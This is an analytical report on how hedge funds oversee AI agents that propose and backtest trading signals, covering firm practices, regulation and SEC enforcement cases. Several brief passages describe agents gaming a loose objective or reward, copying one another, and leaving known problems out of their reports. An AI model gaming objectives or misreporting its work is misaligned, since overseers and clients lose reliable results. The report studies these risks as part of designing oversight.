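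Man's staff have said little about specific errors. Fang names hallucination, look-ahead bias and multiple testing as problems Man encountered while building the system, but doesn't describe a faulty signal or say which check caught it. Smaller firms have been more open. Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* reports the mistakes an agent made when a research firm had it replicate nine published stock-market patterns. The firm's staff re-ran the leading candidates on a second, independent backtesting engine, which can expose errors that a reader of the first program would miss.

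### How many signals passed

Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* quotes Fang as saying that AlphaGPT had produced "several dozen" signals approved for live trading by July 2025. A year later, Man's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, gave a smaller number on the podcast *Odd Lots*. He thought that "15 or 20 models" had gone through the whole process and that a human investment committee had approved them to trade clients' assets, according to The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*.

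A running total of approvals can't fall, so the two men were probably counting different things, or one of them was speaking loosely. One may have counted signals and the other models, which might each combine several signals. The timing gives this explanation some support, because Collier said that Man had been building the system for about a year and a half, so the several dozen signals would have passed in roughly the first six months. But neither Fang nor Collier defines the unit, so their statements aren't enough to reconcile the figures.

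Both figures also omit the number of submissions. Twenty approvals from 25 submissions would suggest a lenient committee, while 20 from 20,000 would suggest strict filtering, a lot of luck, or both.

Even an approval rate wouldn't show whether the committee chooses well. Suppose two committees each review 100 strategies, of which 20 work, and each approves 20. Both have a 20% approval rate, but the first picks 16 that work, while the second picks at random and gets about four.

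### Arrangements at other firms

Second-hand accounts of firms' practices should be read with some care. Sury writes that Bridgewater's dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off any suggested trade, and that at D. E. Shaw individual desks build their own tools while a central team enforces prompt logging and rules on which models they may use. Sury also writes that firms like these, including Man, don't use language models to generate trading signals autonomously. But according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*, Collier has said that Man's agents do come up with their own profitable ideas, although committees still vet them.

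At Bridgewater, investors make choices much earlier in the work, according to a talk by Sam Green of the firm's AIA Labs, reported in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026). Agents present research topics, summaries and evidence, and the investors decide which topics to pursue. Their findings then go into Vault, a repository of more than 100 million documents, where later research can draw on them. Reusing findings saves work, but an error that an investor overlooks could be reused months later as supporting evidence. Labelling each finding with the name of the person who checked it would help.

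Citadel encourages its fundamental teams, which study individual companies, to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to form investment theses, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. In AlphaGPT, by contrast, the agent proposes ideas and people object to them. Citadel's arrangement is safer in one respect, because a bad idea can lose money, whereas a bad objection wastes some time. Some Citadel teams have gone further and built AI versions of themselves that do independent research. Andrew Janian, the firm's interim technology chief, said strict controls keep agents inside designated environments.

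John Feminella, who works on Two Sigma's systems but was speaking in a personal capacity, told the conference Robinson covered that the firm automatically registers agents built with approved internal frameworks, recording their owner, purpose and tools. The register can't list agents built outside those frameworks. Tushara Fernando, Man's head of data and AI, said on *Odd Lots* that agents account for a growing share of spending on models and that the firm hasn't settled which department owns their workflows.

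| Firm | What agents do | What people decide | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man Group | Propose, code and backtest signals | Whether a signal passes review and the committee | Staff |
| Bridgewater | Suggest research topics and trades | Which topics to pursue; whether to trade | Staff on topics, Sury on trades |
| Citadel | Research, and challenge people's ideas | The investment thesis, in fundamental teams | Staff |
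| D. E. Shaw | Varies by desk | Central rules on models and logging | Sury |
| Two Sigma | Varies by agent | How much scrutiny each kind of agent needs (Feminella's proposal) | A staff member, speaking personally |
| Coatue | Research tasks that suit neither simple software nor a person | What the findings mean for the portfolio, in some cases | Staff |

Man's is the only one of these accounts that follows a signal all the way from idea to committee.

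### One person and four agents

Bracket22 has no committee, and its founder, Brian Kelly, makes the final decision. He trades cryptocurrencies, shares and commodities with his own money. Hedgeweek's *Bracket22's AI-only hedge fund model cuts costs* describes three of his agents. Steffi does technical analysis, Desmond works on quantitative strategies, and Houston coordinates the others. The fourth agent is Doocy, whose job is to find flaws in their reasoning and try to overturn it, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*.

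Kelly keeps the specialists apart so that each reaches its own view first. This is sensible because Gao and Xiao's agents copied one another when they could. Wallstreetcn notes that agents with similar models and data may still share a blind spot. In *Agentic Workflows for Alpha Research*, Kinlay also separates roles, using four model calls with different instructions, because a single agent that can run code under a loose objective tends to game that objective.

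An agent told to criticize everything will also criticize good strategies. Ulesov and colleagues found that one auditor raised more false alarms when given a tougher role. Kelly could test how useful Doocy is by giving it some strategies with known faults and some without, and counting its objections to each group.

Kelly estimates that his previous fund, with seven or eight employees, spent about $5 million a year on staff and related expenses, while the agents and computing at Bracket22 cost $30,000 to $40,000. The second figure leaves out his own time, and Bracket22 has no outside clients to serve. He also estimates that he is at least ten times as productive. But he has published no returns, Sharpe ratio, largest loss or comparison with an index, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents' research makes money.

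At Bracket22, Kelly designed the agents and is the only person who judges their work, so no colleague would notice if he were tired or liked an idea too much. That risk may be reasonable for him because he bears the whole loss, but it is harder to justify at a firm that manages clients' money.

Other firms built around AI have outside backers. Epicenter Capital has three people and an AI bot called Eve that oversees dozens of other agents, according to *Meet Eve, AI Brain Behind Ex-Coatue Trader's Fund* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). According to *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026), AI handles every trade at Standard Signal, which is opening its fund to investors and reports a Sharpe ratio above 3. Zhang's QQQ options rule also had a ratio above 3 before it failed its final test, so an investor should ask how long Standard Signal's record is and whether it includes all costs.

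### Where people should sit

Almost every large firm says it keeps a human in the loop, but the phrase covers very different jobs. FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026) reports that Antoine Forterre, Man Group's finance and operating chief, used it for a process in which agents reduce information about companies to a few key questions, cutting the time for this analysis by 80%. A person who reads only those questions is less likely to spot an omission than one who reads the filings.

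Staff at Man describe the human role in three ways. Fang says people review every step, Collier stresses the committee's decision before money is committed, and Fernando wants staff to act as "a conductor of these agents" who oversees the whole process. These accounts imply different uses of a reviewer's time, but they don't necessarily conflict, because Fernando was talking about the kind of people Man should hire, not about approving signals.

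Reviewing every step can stop an error before anything is built on it, but this is hard to do at high volume. If a careful review takes three hours, reviewing 1,000 candidates takes 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Andrew Ang, who used to run factor investing at BlackRock, has built a system of roughly 50 agents, according to *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*. A person who had to approve every handoff in a system that size would soon stop reading them, as Anthropic's paid testers did with permission requests.

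A committee that meets at the end, before money is committed, can spend its time on the few candidates that matter, and a bad idea has used only computing time by then. The main objection comes from a March 2026 investment panel, which warned that errors can spread through a chain of agent decisions before they reach any human checkpoint, and that current governance isn't designed to catch this (summarised in CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers*, 2026).

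Suppose a data agent dates company earnings to the end of the quarter instead of the day of release. The research agent finds a strong signal, the evaluating agent confirms it with the same data, and a third agent writes a clear report. The committee then receives several documents that agree but are all wrong for the same reason. Someone has to trace a few numbers back to the original announcements to find the error, because more discussion of the report won't reveal it.

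When a firm approves the process as a whole, people test the system instead of each result, for example by planting errors and counting how many get through. This suits faults that repeat, such as the misdated earnings, which would affect every signal built on that dataset. James Hadfield, a risk executive on the panel, described staff starting to use an approved tool for a purpose nobody approved. Process tests suit this problem too, because a committee that looks at one signal at a time could easily miss it. But they can miss a fault that occurs only once, in the strategy the firm funds.

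A firm can combine the three by having people check the places where one error would affect many later steps, such as the shared data, the evaluator's code and the written hypothesis. Automated gates can then screen the candidates, and the committee can closely examine those that pass. Before the committee votes, someone who didn't build the signal should trace part of the result back to its source.

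None of this helps if the people involved defer to the agent. Hedgeweek reports that Greg Bond, Man's chief investment officer, calls that danger "cognitive surrender". Speakers at a recent Bloomberg event stressed the need for a human in the loop, and Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asks how long that will last. Cost will push firms to cut review time as agents produce more, so a firm should decide in advance what evidence would justify cutting it.

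### What outsiders can verify

Firms have reasons to present their processes well. Robinson thinks many now speak publicly because they need to recruit AI specialists. Firms also have reasons to keep details private because, as the asset manager Robeco (2026) argues, their real advantage may lie in the workflow around the model, including its validation history and human sign-off.

The CFA Institute's summary includes a checklist for people who choose fund managers. Applied to Man's public statements, some of its questions give this:

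| Question | What Man has said | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps do agents handle, and which do people? | Agents propose, code and backtest; people review and approve | How long reviews take and how often they end in rejection |
| How good is the data? | Staff add plain-English descriptions and link datasets with common terms | The results of an independent data audit |
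| What are the pass conditions, and is there a trial period first? | Agents face the same thresholds as human researchers | The thresholds, any adjustment for the number of trials, and the length of any trial period |
| Who answers for a mistake? | A committee approves each model, and "The AI did it" is not an acceptable explanation for a trade | The name or role of the person responsible |

One member of the panel, Julan Al-Yassin of the CFA Institute, argued that results can generally no longer be reproduced because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and that firms should therefore disclose how they used AI and checked its output. Disclosure is useful, but this view of reproducibility is too pessimistic for quantitative signals, because the firm can rerun the saved program even if the agent would now write a different one. A large investor could ask to watch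 a firm rerun one approved backtest.

Auditors can confirm a fund's returns, but if the fund mixes signals from people and agents, the total doesn't show what the agents contributed. Bridgewater's $2 billion AI fund is easier to judge because it is separate. Its chief executive said in 2025 that the fund's excess returns were uncorrelated with those of the firm's human investors, according to AI Street. It would still take a long time to judge the quality of the review from returns, since a fund with a weak review committee can do well for a year by luck.

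Man's monitoring tools should already hold better evidence. The firm could publish how much of the backtested performance of its approved signals persisted in live trading, reporting agent and human signals separately and including retired ones. It could also keep simulating the signals that the committee rejected. If the rejected signals did as well as the approved ones, the committee's choices would be adding little.

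## What regulators require and what enforcement cases show

Financial regulators have written few rules about backtests used only inside a firm. Most of their rules cover the models banks rely on, the research brokers send to customers, and the performance figures investment advisers advertise. But internal research is not exempt, because US advisers owe their clients general duties of care. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced those duties against AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and a group of Aegon and Transamerica companies, which together paid almost $600 million in penalties and repayments over faulty or altered models.

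### US guidance on banks' models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that was the main US text on checking financial models for fifteen years. The agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails.

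US banking agencies replaced that text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get the model changed. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance sets no fixed interval for later reviews. Its short passage on documentation no longer includes the test of whether a reader unfamiliar with the model could understand it.

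The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't bind hedge funds or independent asset managers. It doesn't strictly bind banks either. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it may well cover the signals that an agent produces. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A trained model that predicts stock returns fits that definition whether a person or an agent wrote it, while a one-line momentum formula may be too simple to count. The sensible reading is that a bank should validate an agent's signal as it would any other, and decide separately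 how to control the agent.

The guidance recommends assessing risk across models as well as one at a time, because several models may depend on the same data or assumptions. This is particularly relevant to agents, since an agent that builds forty signals on one dataset with misdated earnings creates that risk, and forty separate validations could all miss it.

Regulators may do more. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

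### The OCC's framework for agents

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for judging how banks use agents and other AI. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, which doesn't refer only to systems smarter than people.

The main principle is that controls could increase with the damage a failure would do, regardless of how advanced the technology is. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a basic rule-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

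A research agent that writes code and reports but places no orders is still not low-risk if the bank trades on its signals. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists financial impact and reversibility among the factors that could determine the risk level. By that standard, the same agent needs light control while it explores ideas and much stricter control once a committee might fund one of them.

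The framework also distinguishes two human roles. A *human in the loop* reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, which this reference calls a sign-off. A *human on the loop* monitors the system and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, this person needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Someone who receives an agent's log the next morning has the authority but can no longer stop the search.

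Before deployment, a bank may document what the agent is and is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework uses "may" throughout because it guides examiners and creates no duties for banks.

### Brokers' research reports

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms and has binding rules on who approves research. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a registered principal, a supervisor with the required qualifications, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A supervisory analyst can approve research reports on shares and bonds instead. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) restates the categories, which depend on who receives the document:

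| Who receives an agent's report on a stock | Approval before use |
|---|---|
| More than 25 retail customers within 30 days | A registered principal or supervisory analyst |
| 25 or fewer retail customers | The firm can set its own review procedures |
| Institutional investors only | None, if the firm has written procedures for review |
| The firm's own investment committee | None under these rules |

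The last row follows from FINRA's definition of an equity research report, which excludes internal communications that no current or prospective customer receives. According to FINRA, the third row also covers third-party research reports if the broker distributes them only to institutional investors.

These approvals protect customers from misleading documents, but they don't require anyone to rerun a backtest. An approver could check every disclosure in a report and still miss a silent failure in the backtest.

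FINRA's advice on agents is more relevant to research but mostly voluntary. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs for errors. It also warns that a badly designed reward can lead an agent to optimise for the wrong thing. In research, the highest Sharpe ratio in the design period would be such a reward. FINRA says the report adds no legal requirements, but its existing supervision rule still applies to firms that use agents.

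Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists six kinds of agent that brokerage firms were starting to explore. None is specifically a research agent. The closest are agents that write and test software and agents that execute trades. The trade-execution agents also generate strategies, which removes the natural stopping point between research and trading.

A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The article covers FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. The report's suggestions include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. A research agent without brokerage credentials already meets the last suggestion.

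### Advertised backtests and advisers' records

The SEC's Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, applies to registered investment advisers, including many hedge fund managers. It classes backtests as *hypothetical performance*. An adviser that advertises a backtest must have procedures to ensure that it is relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. The adviser must also give that audience enough information to understand how the adviser calculated the result and the risks of relying on it.

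The rule doesn't expressly require advisers to disclose the number of trials. Suppose an adviser advertised the strategy from Gencay's main search, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The advertisement could describe the formula, dates and costs correctly without mentioning that this was the best of 102 attempts. A reader can't properly judge the ratio without that fact, so a careful adviser would include it.

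In September 2023, nine advisers agreed to pay the SEC a combined $850,000 for advertising hypothetical performance on their websites without the procedures its marketing rule requires. The rule's conditions on hypothetical performance don't apply when an adviser shows a backtest to a private-fund investor one to one. Many hedge fund investors see backtests in such meetings, so they have to rely on the general ban on misleading statements and on their own questions.

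A separate SEC rule on books and records requires advisers to keep, generally for five years, the working papers that show how they calculated any performance they advertise. For an agent's backtest, these would probably include the data, the code and the simulated trades, but it's unclear whether they would include the failed trials. A firm can therefore satisfy the rule and still lack the full record of trials that a second researcher would need.

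The most general provision, which also reaches furthest into internal research, requires registered advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the law and to review them every year. Many advisers may not have adapted these policies to AI, since *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of it. The SEC's examination priorities for 2027 include "super intelligence threats", according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

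### Hong Kong, Singapore, the UK and the EU

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on language models in November 2024. It applies to licensed firms that use them in regulated activities, even if another company built the model. Senior management remains responsible, and firms must manage risks from the model, cyberattacks and outside suppliers.

The circular treats investment advice and research for clients as high-risk. For these uses, a firm should validate the model, test whether small changes to a prompt alter the answer, and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The general principles also cover a signal that stays inside the firm, but the stricter steps do not clearly apply to it. A fact check would also miss many faulty backtests, because each number in the report may match the agent's flawed calculation.

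In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines for financial institutions generally. Institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate the risk of each one and apply controls throughout its life cycle. The guidelines would also cover internal research. Details such as the treatment of agents could change, so firms should check the final text before relying on the proposal.

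In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024. They cover all models at banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They call for a model inventory, independent validation and a senior manager responsible for model risk management overall. Investment managers answer to the Financial Conduct Authority, which said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those rules make named senior managers accountable for their areas, including when an AI agent does the work.

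The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, which in finance include credit scoring for individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment research. EU investment law is more relevant. Under it, firms that show clients simulated past performance must base it on the real history of the same or closely related assets or indices, and warn prominently that the figures are simulated. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in May 2024 that firms using AI in services to retail investors remain fully responsible for the outcome and should keep records of how they use it.

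| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Main checkpoint or document | Does it cover internal research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, 2026 | Mainly large banks; not enforceable | Independent challenge; validation before use | Many signals, but not the agents |
| OCC framework, 2026 | OCC examiners | Documented purpose; review that depends on consequences | Yes, at the banks they examine, but without new duties |
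| FINRA's research approval rules | US brokers | Approval by a qualified person | No |
| SEC marketing and records rules | Registered advisers | Explanation of the backtest; working papers | Mostly once the firm advertises the result |
| SEC compliance rule | Registered advisers | Written policies and an annual review | Yes, in general terms |
| Hong Kong circular, 2024 | Licensed firms | Validation; human check before output reaches clients | General principles only |
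| Singapore's proposal, 2025 | Financial institutions | AI inventory and risk ratings | Yes, as proposed |
| UK model principles, 2024 | Banks with approved capital models | Inventory; independent validation | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed systems | Risk management, records and human oversight | No |

### AXA Rosenberg: a concealed coding error

AXA Rosenberg chose stocks with a system that had three main parts. One estimated returns, one measured risk, and an *optimiser* combined the two to choose a portfolio. In April 2007, programmers made a mistake in the code linking the risk part to the optimiser, which left some risk figures as decimals when the optimiser needed percentages. In a simplified example, a risk of 5% would arrive as 0.05 instead of 5, a hundredth of its proper size. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to risks that many stocks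 share, such as exposure to one industry.

An AXA Rosenberg employee found the coding error in June 2009. According to the SEC's order of February 2011, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it straight away. The firm corrected the code later that year but didn't tell clients until April 2010. The error had cost them about $217 million across more than 600 portfolios. AXA Rosenberg repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, separately agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

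Testing missed the error for more than two years, and the firm's controls then failed to stop staff who knew about it from concealing it from management and clients. Giving the optimiser a handful of stocks and comparing its choice with an independently calculated portfolio is a better check for such an error than keeping a perfect archive, because rerunning the saved code would have reproduced the same wrong portfolios.

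Agents could easily make this kind of mistake, since a missing conversion produces no error message and the output still looks like a sensible portfolio. The second failure is less clearly relevant to them. An agent has no reputation to protect, but it may leave a known problem out of its report, and the people responsible for it have the same reasons to stay silent as Rosenberg's staff did. Automatically sending error logs to someone outside the research team would help with both failures.

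### Aegon and Transamerica: models that nobody validated

Aegon USA Investment Management used quantitative models to run funds and other products that its Transamerica affiliates offered to investors. The SEC found in August 2018 that an inexperienced junior analyst had developed the models alone and that they contained numerous errors. The firm hadn't confirmed that the models worked as intended before using them. When the companies learned of the errors, they stopped using the models but didn't tell investors why.

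The models had guided 15 products and strategies between 2011 and 2015. Four companies paid $97.6 million to settle the case, including a $36.3 million penalty. Two former executives also paid $65,000 and $25,000.

This case is probably the closest match to research by agents. A firm that lets an agent write a model and then launches a fund without an independent check repeats the manager's mistake, with the agent in the analyst's place. Skipping the check may be more tempting with an agent, because its code usually runs and comes with a fluent explanation. When the work comes from a junior analyst, a manager at least has a reminder that somebody should check it.

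The case also shows that an outside adviser's name on a product doesn't mean its models were validated. Transamerica's companies paid part of the settlement even though an analyst at another firm had built the models. A fund company that buys signals from a firm run largely by agents should ask for evidence that someone tested the signals.

### Two Sigma: changes after approval

At Two Sigma, the problem arose after models had passed review. Some of the values that controlled live models were stored in a database that many employees could edit. Staff had identified this weakness by March 2019, but the firm didn't fix it until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher changed 14 models without permission, and the firm made trades for clients that it otherwise wouldn't have made.

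Some funds and accounts did better as a result, and others did worse by $165 million in total. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and, in January 2025, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The penalties were not for the model changes alone, because the SEC's order also covered separation agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not filed complaints with any government agency. In September 2025, the SEC sued the researcher, alleging that the model changes had increased his pay.

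A review of the models' code could have missed the changes, because the changed values were stored elsewhere. The approved version therefore has to include the parameters and settings, and the trading system should block anything that doesn't match it. The identity check that Mao and colleagues tested detected swapped strategies in a similar way.

An agent should not have permission to write to that database. More generally, a firm needs someone with the authority and a deadline to fix known weaknesses. Two Sigma lacked such a person, even though its staff knew of the weakness for more than four years. Such a delay would be more dangerous with agents that can make many small changes in an hour.

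### What these cases imply for agents

All three cases involved failures by people and firms, not AI agents. The SEC held the firms responsible for testing models, controlling changes and telling clients about errors, and those duties would probably still apply if an agent wrote the code. However, the firms settled, so no court reviewed the SEC's reasoning, and a future case could depend on details that were absent from these three.

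The cases don't show whether agents make such errors more or less often than people. Three large settlements are also a poor sample because they leave out firms whose checks worked and errors too small to attract the SEC's attention.

None of the three cases involved overfitting either. The SEC penalised the firms for concealed errors, missing validation and uncontrolled changes. A firm that tests 10,000 ideas, funds the best one without correcting for the number of tests and loses money may not have broken a specific rule, provided it described its process accurately. Whether firms limit the number of trials and keep a holdout untouched therefore depends largely on their own standards and on investors who ask about these practices.

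### Why agents' errors may stay private

A firm that catches an agent's error before trading has no client to repay and usually no duty to publish anything. The same is often true if the error reaches a fund that trades only the firm's own money. Disclosure would alarm investors, help competitors and perhaps invite lawsuits. Even when a firm has to compensate clients, it can truthfully describe the cause as a coding error without mentioning that an agent wrote the code.

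Enforcement is also slow. The SEC's orders came nearly four years after AXA Rosenberg's error began, about seven years after Aegon's manager began using its models, and more than three years after the first unauthorised change at Two Sigma. If cases about agents take as long, errors in signals approved in mid-2025 would typically become public between 2028 and 2032. Seeing few public cases before then would be weak evidence that agents are safe.

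Some AI enforcement has moved faster because the evidence was in the firms' own advertising. In March 2024, the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false or misleading claims about their use of AI. The SEC could compare those claims with what the firms did, whereas a faulty backtest in a private research system is much harder to find from outside.

Regulators could learn about such errors sooner through confidential reports. US pilots already report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. A similar system for investment firms could collect reports of errors that a gate or reviewer caught in time and record which check caught each one.
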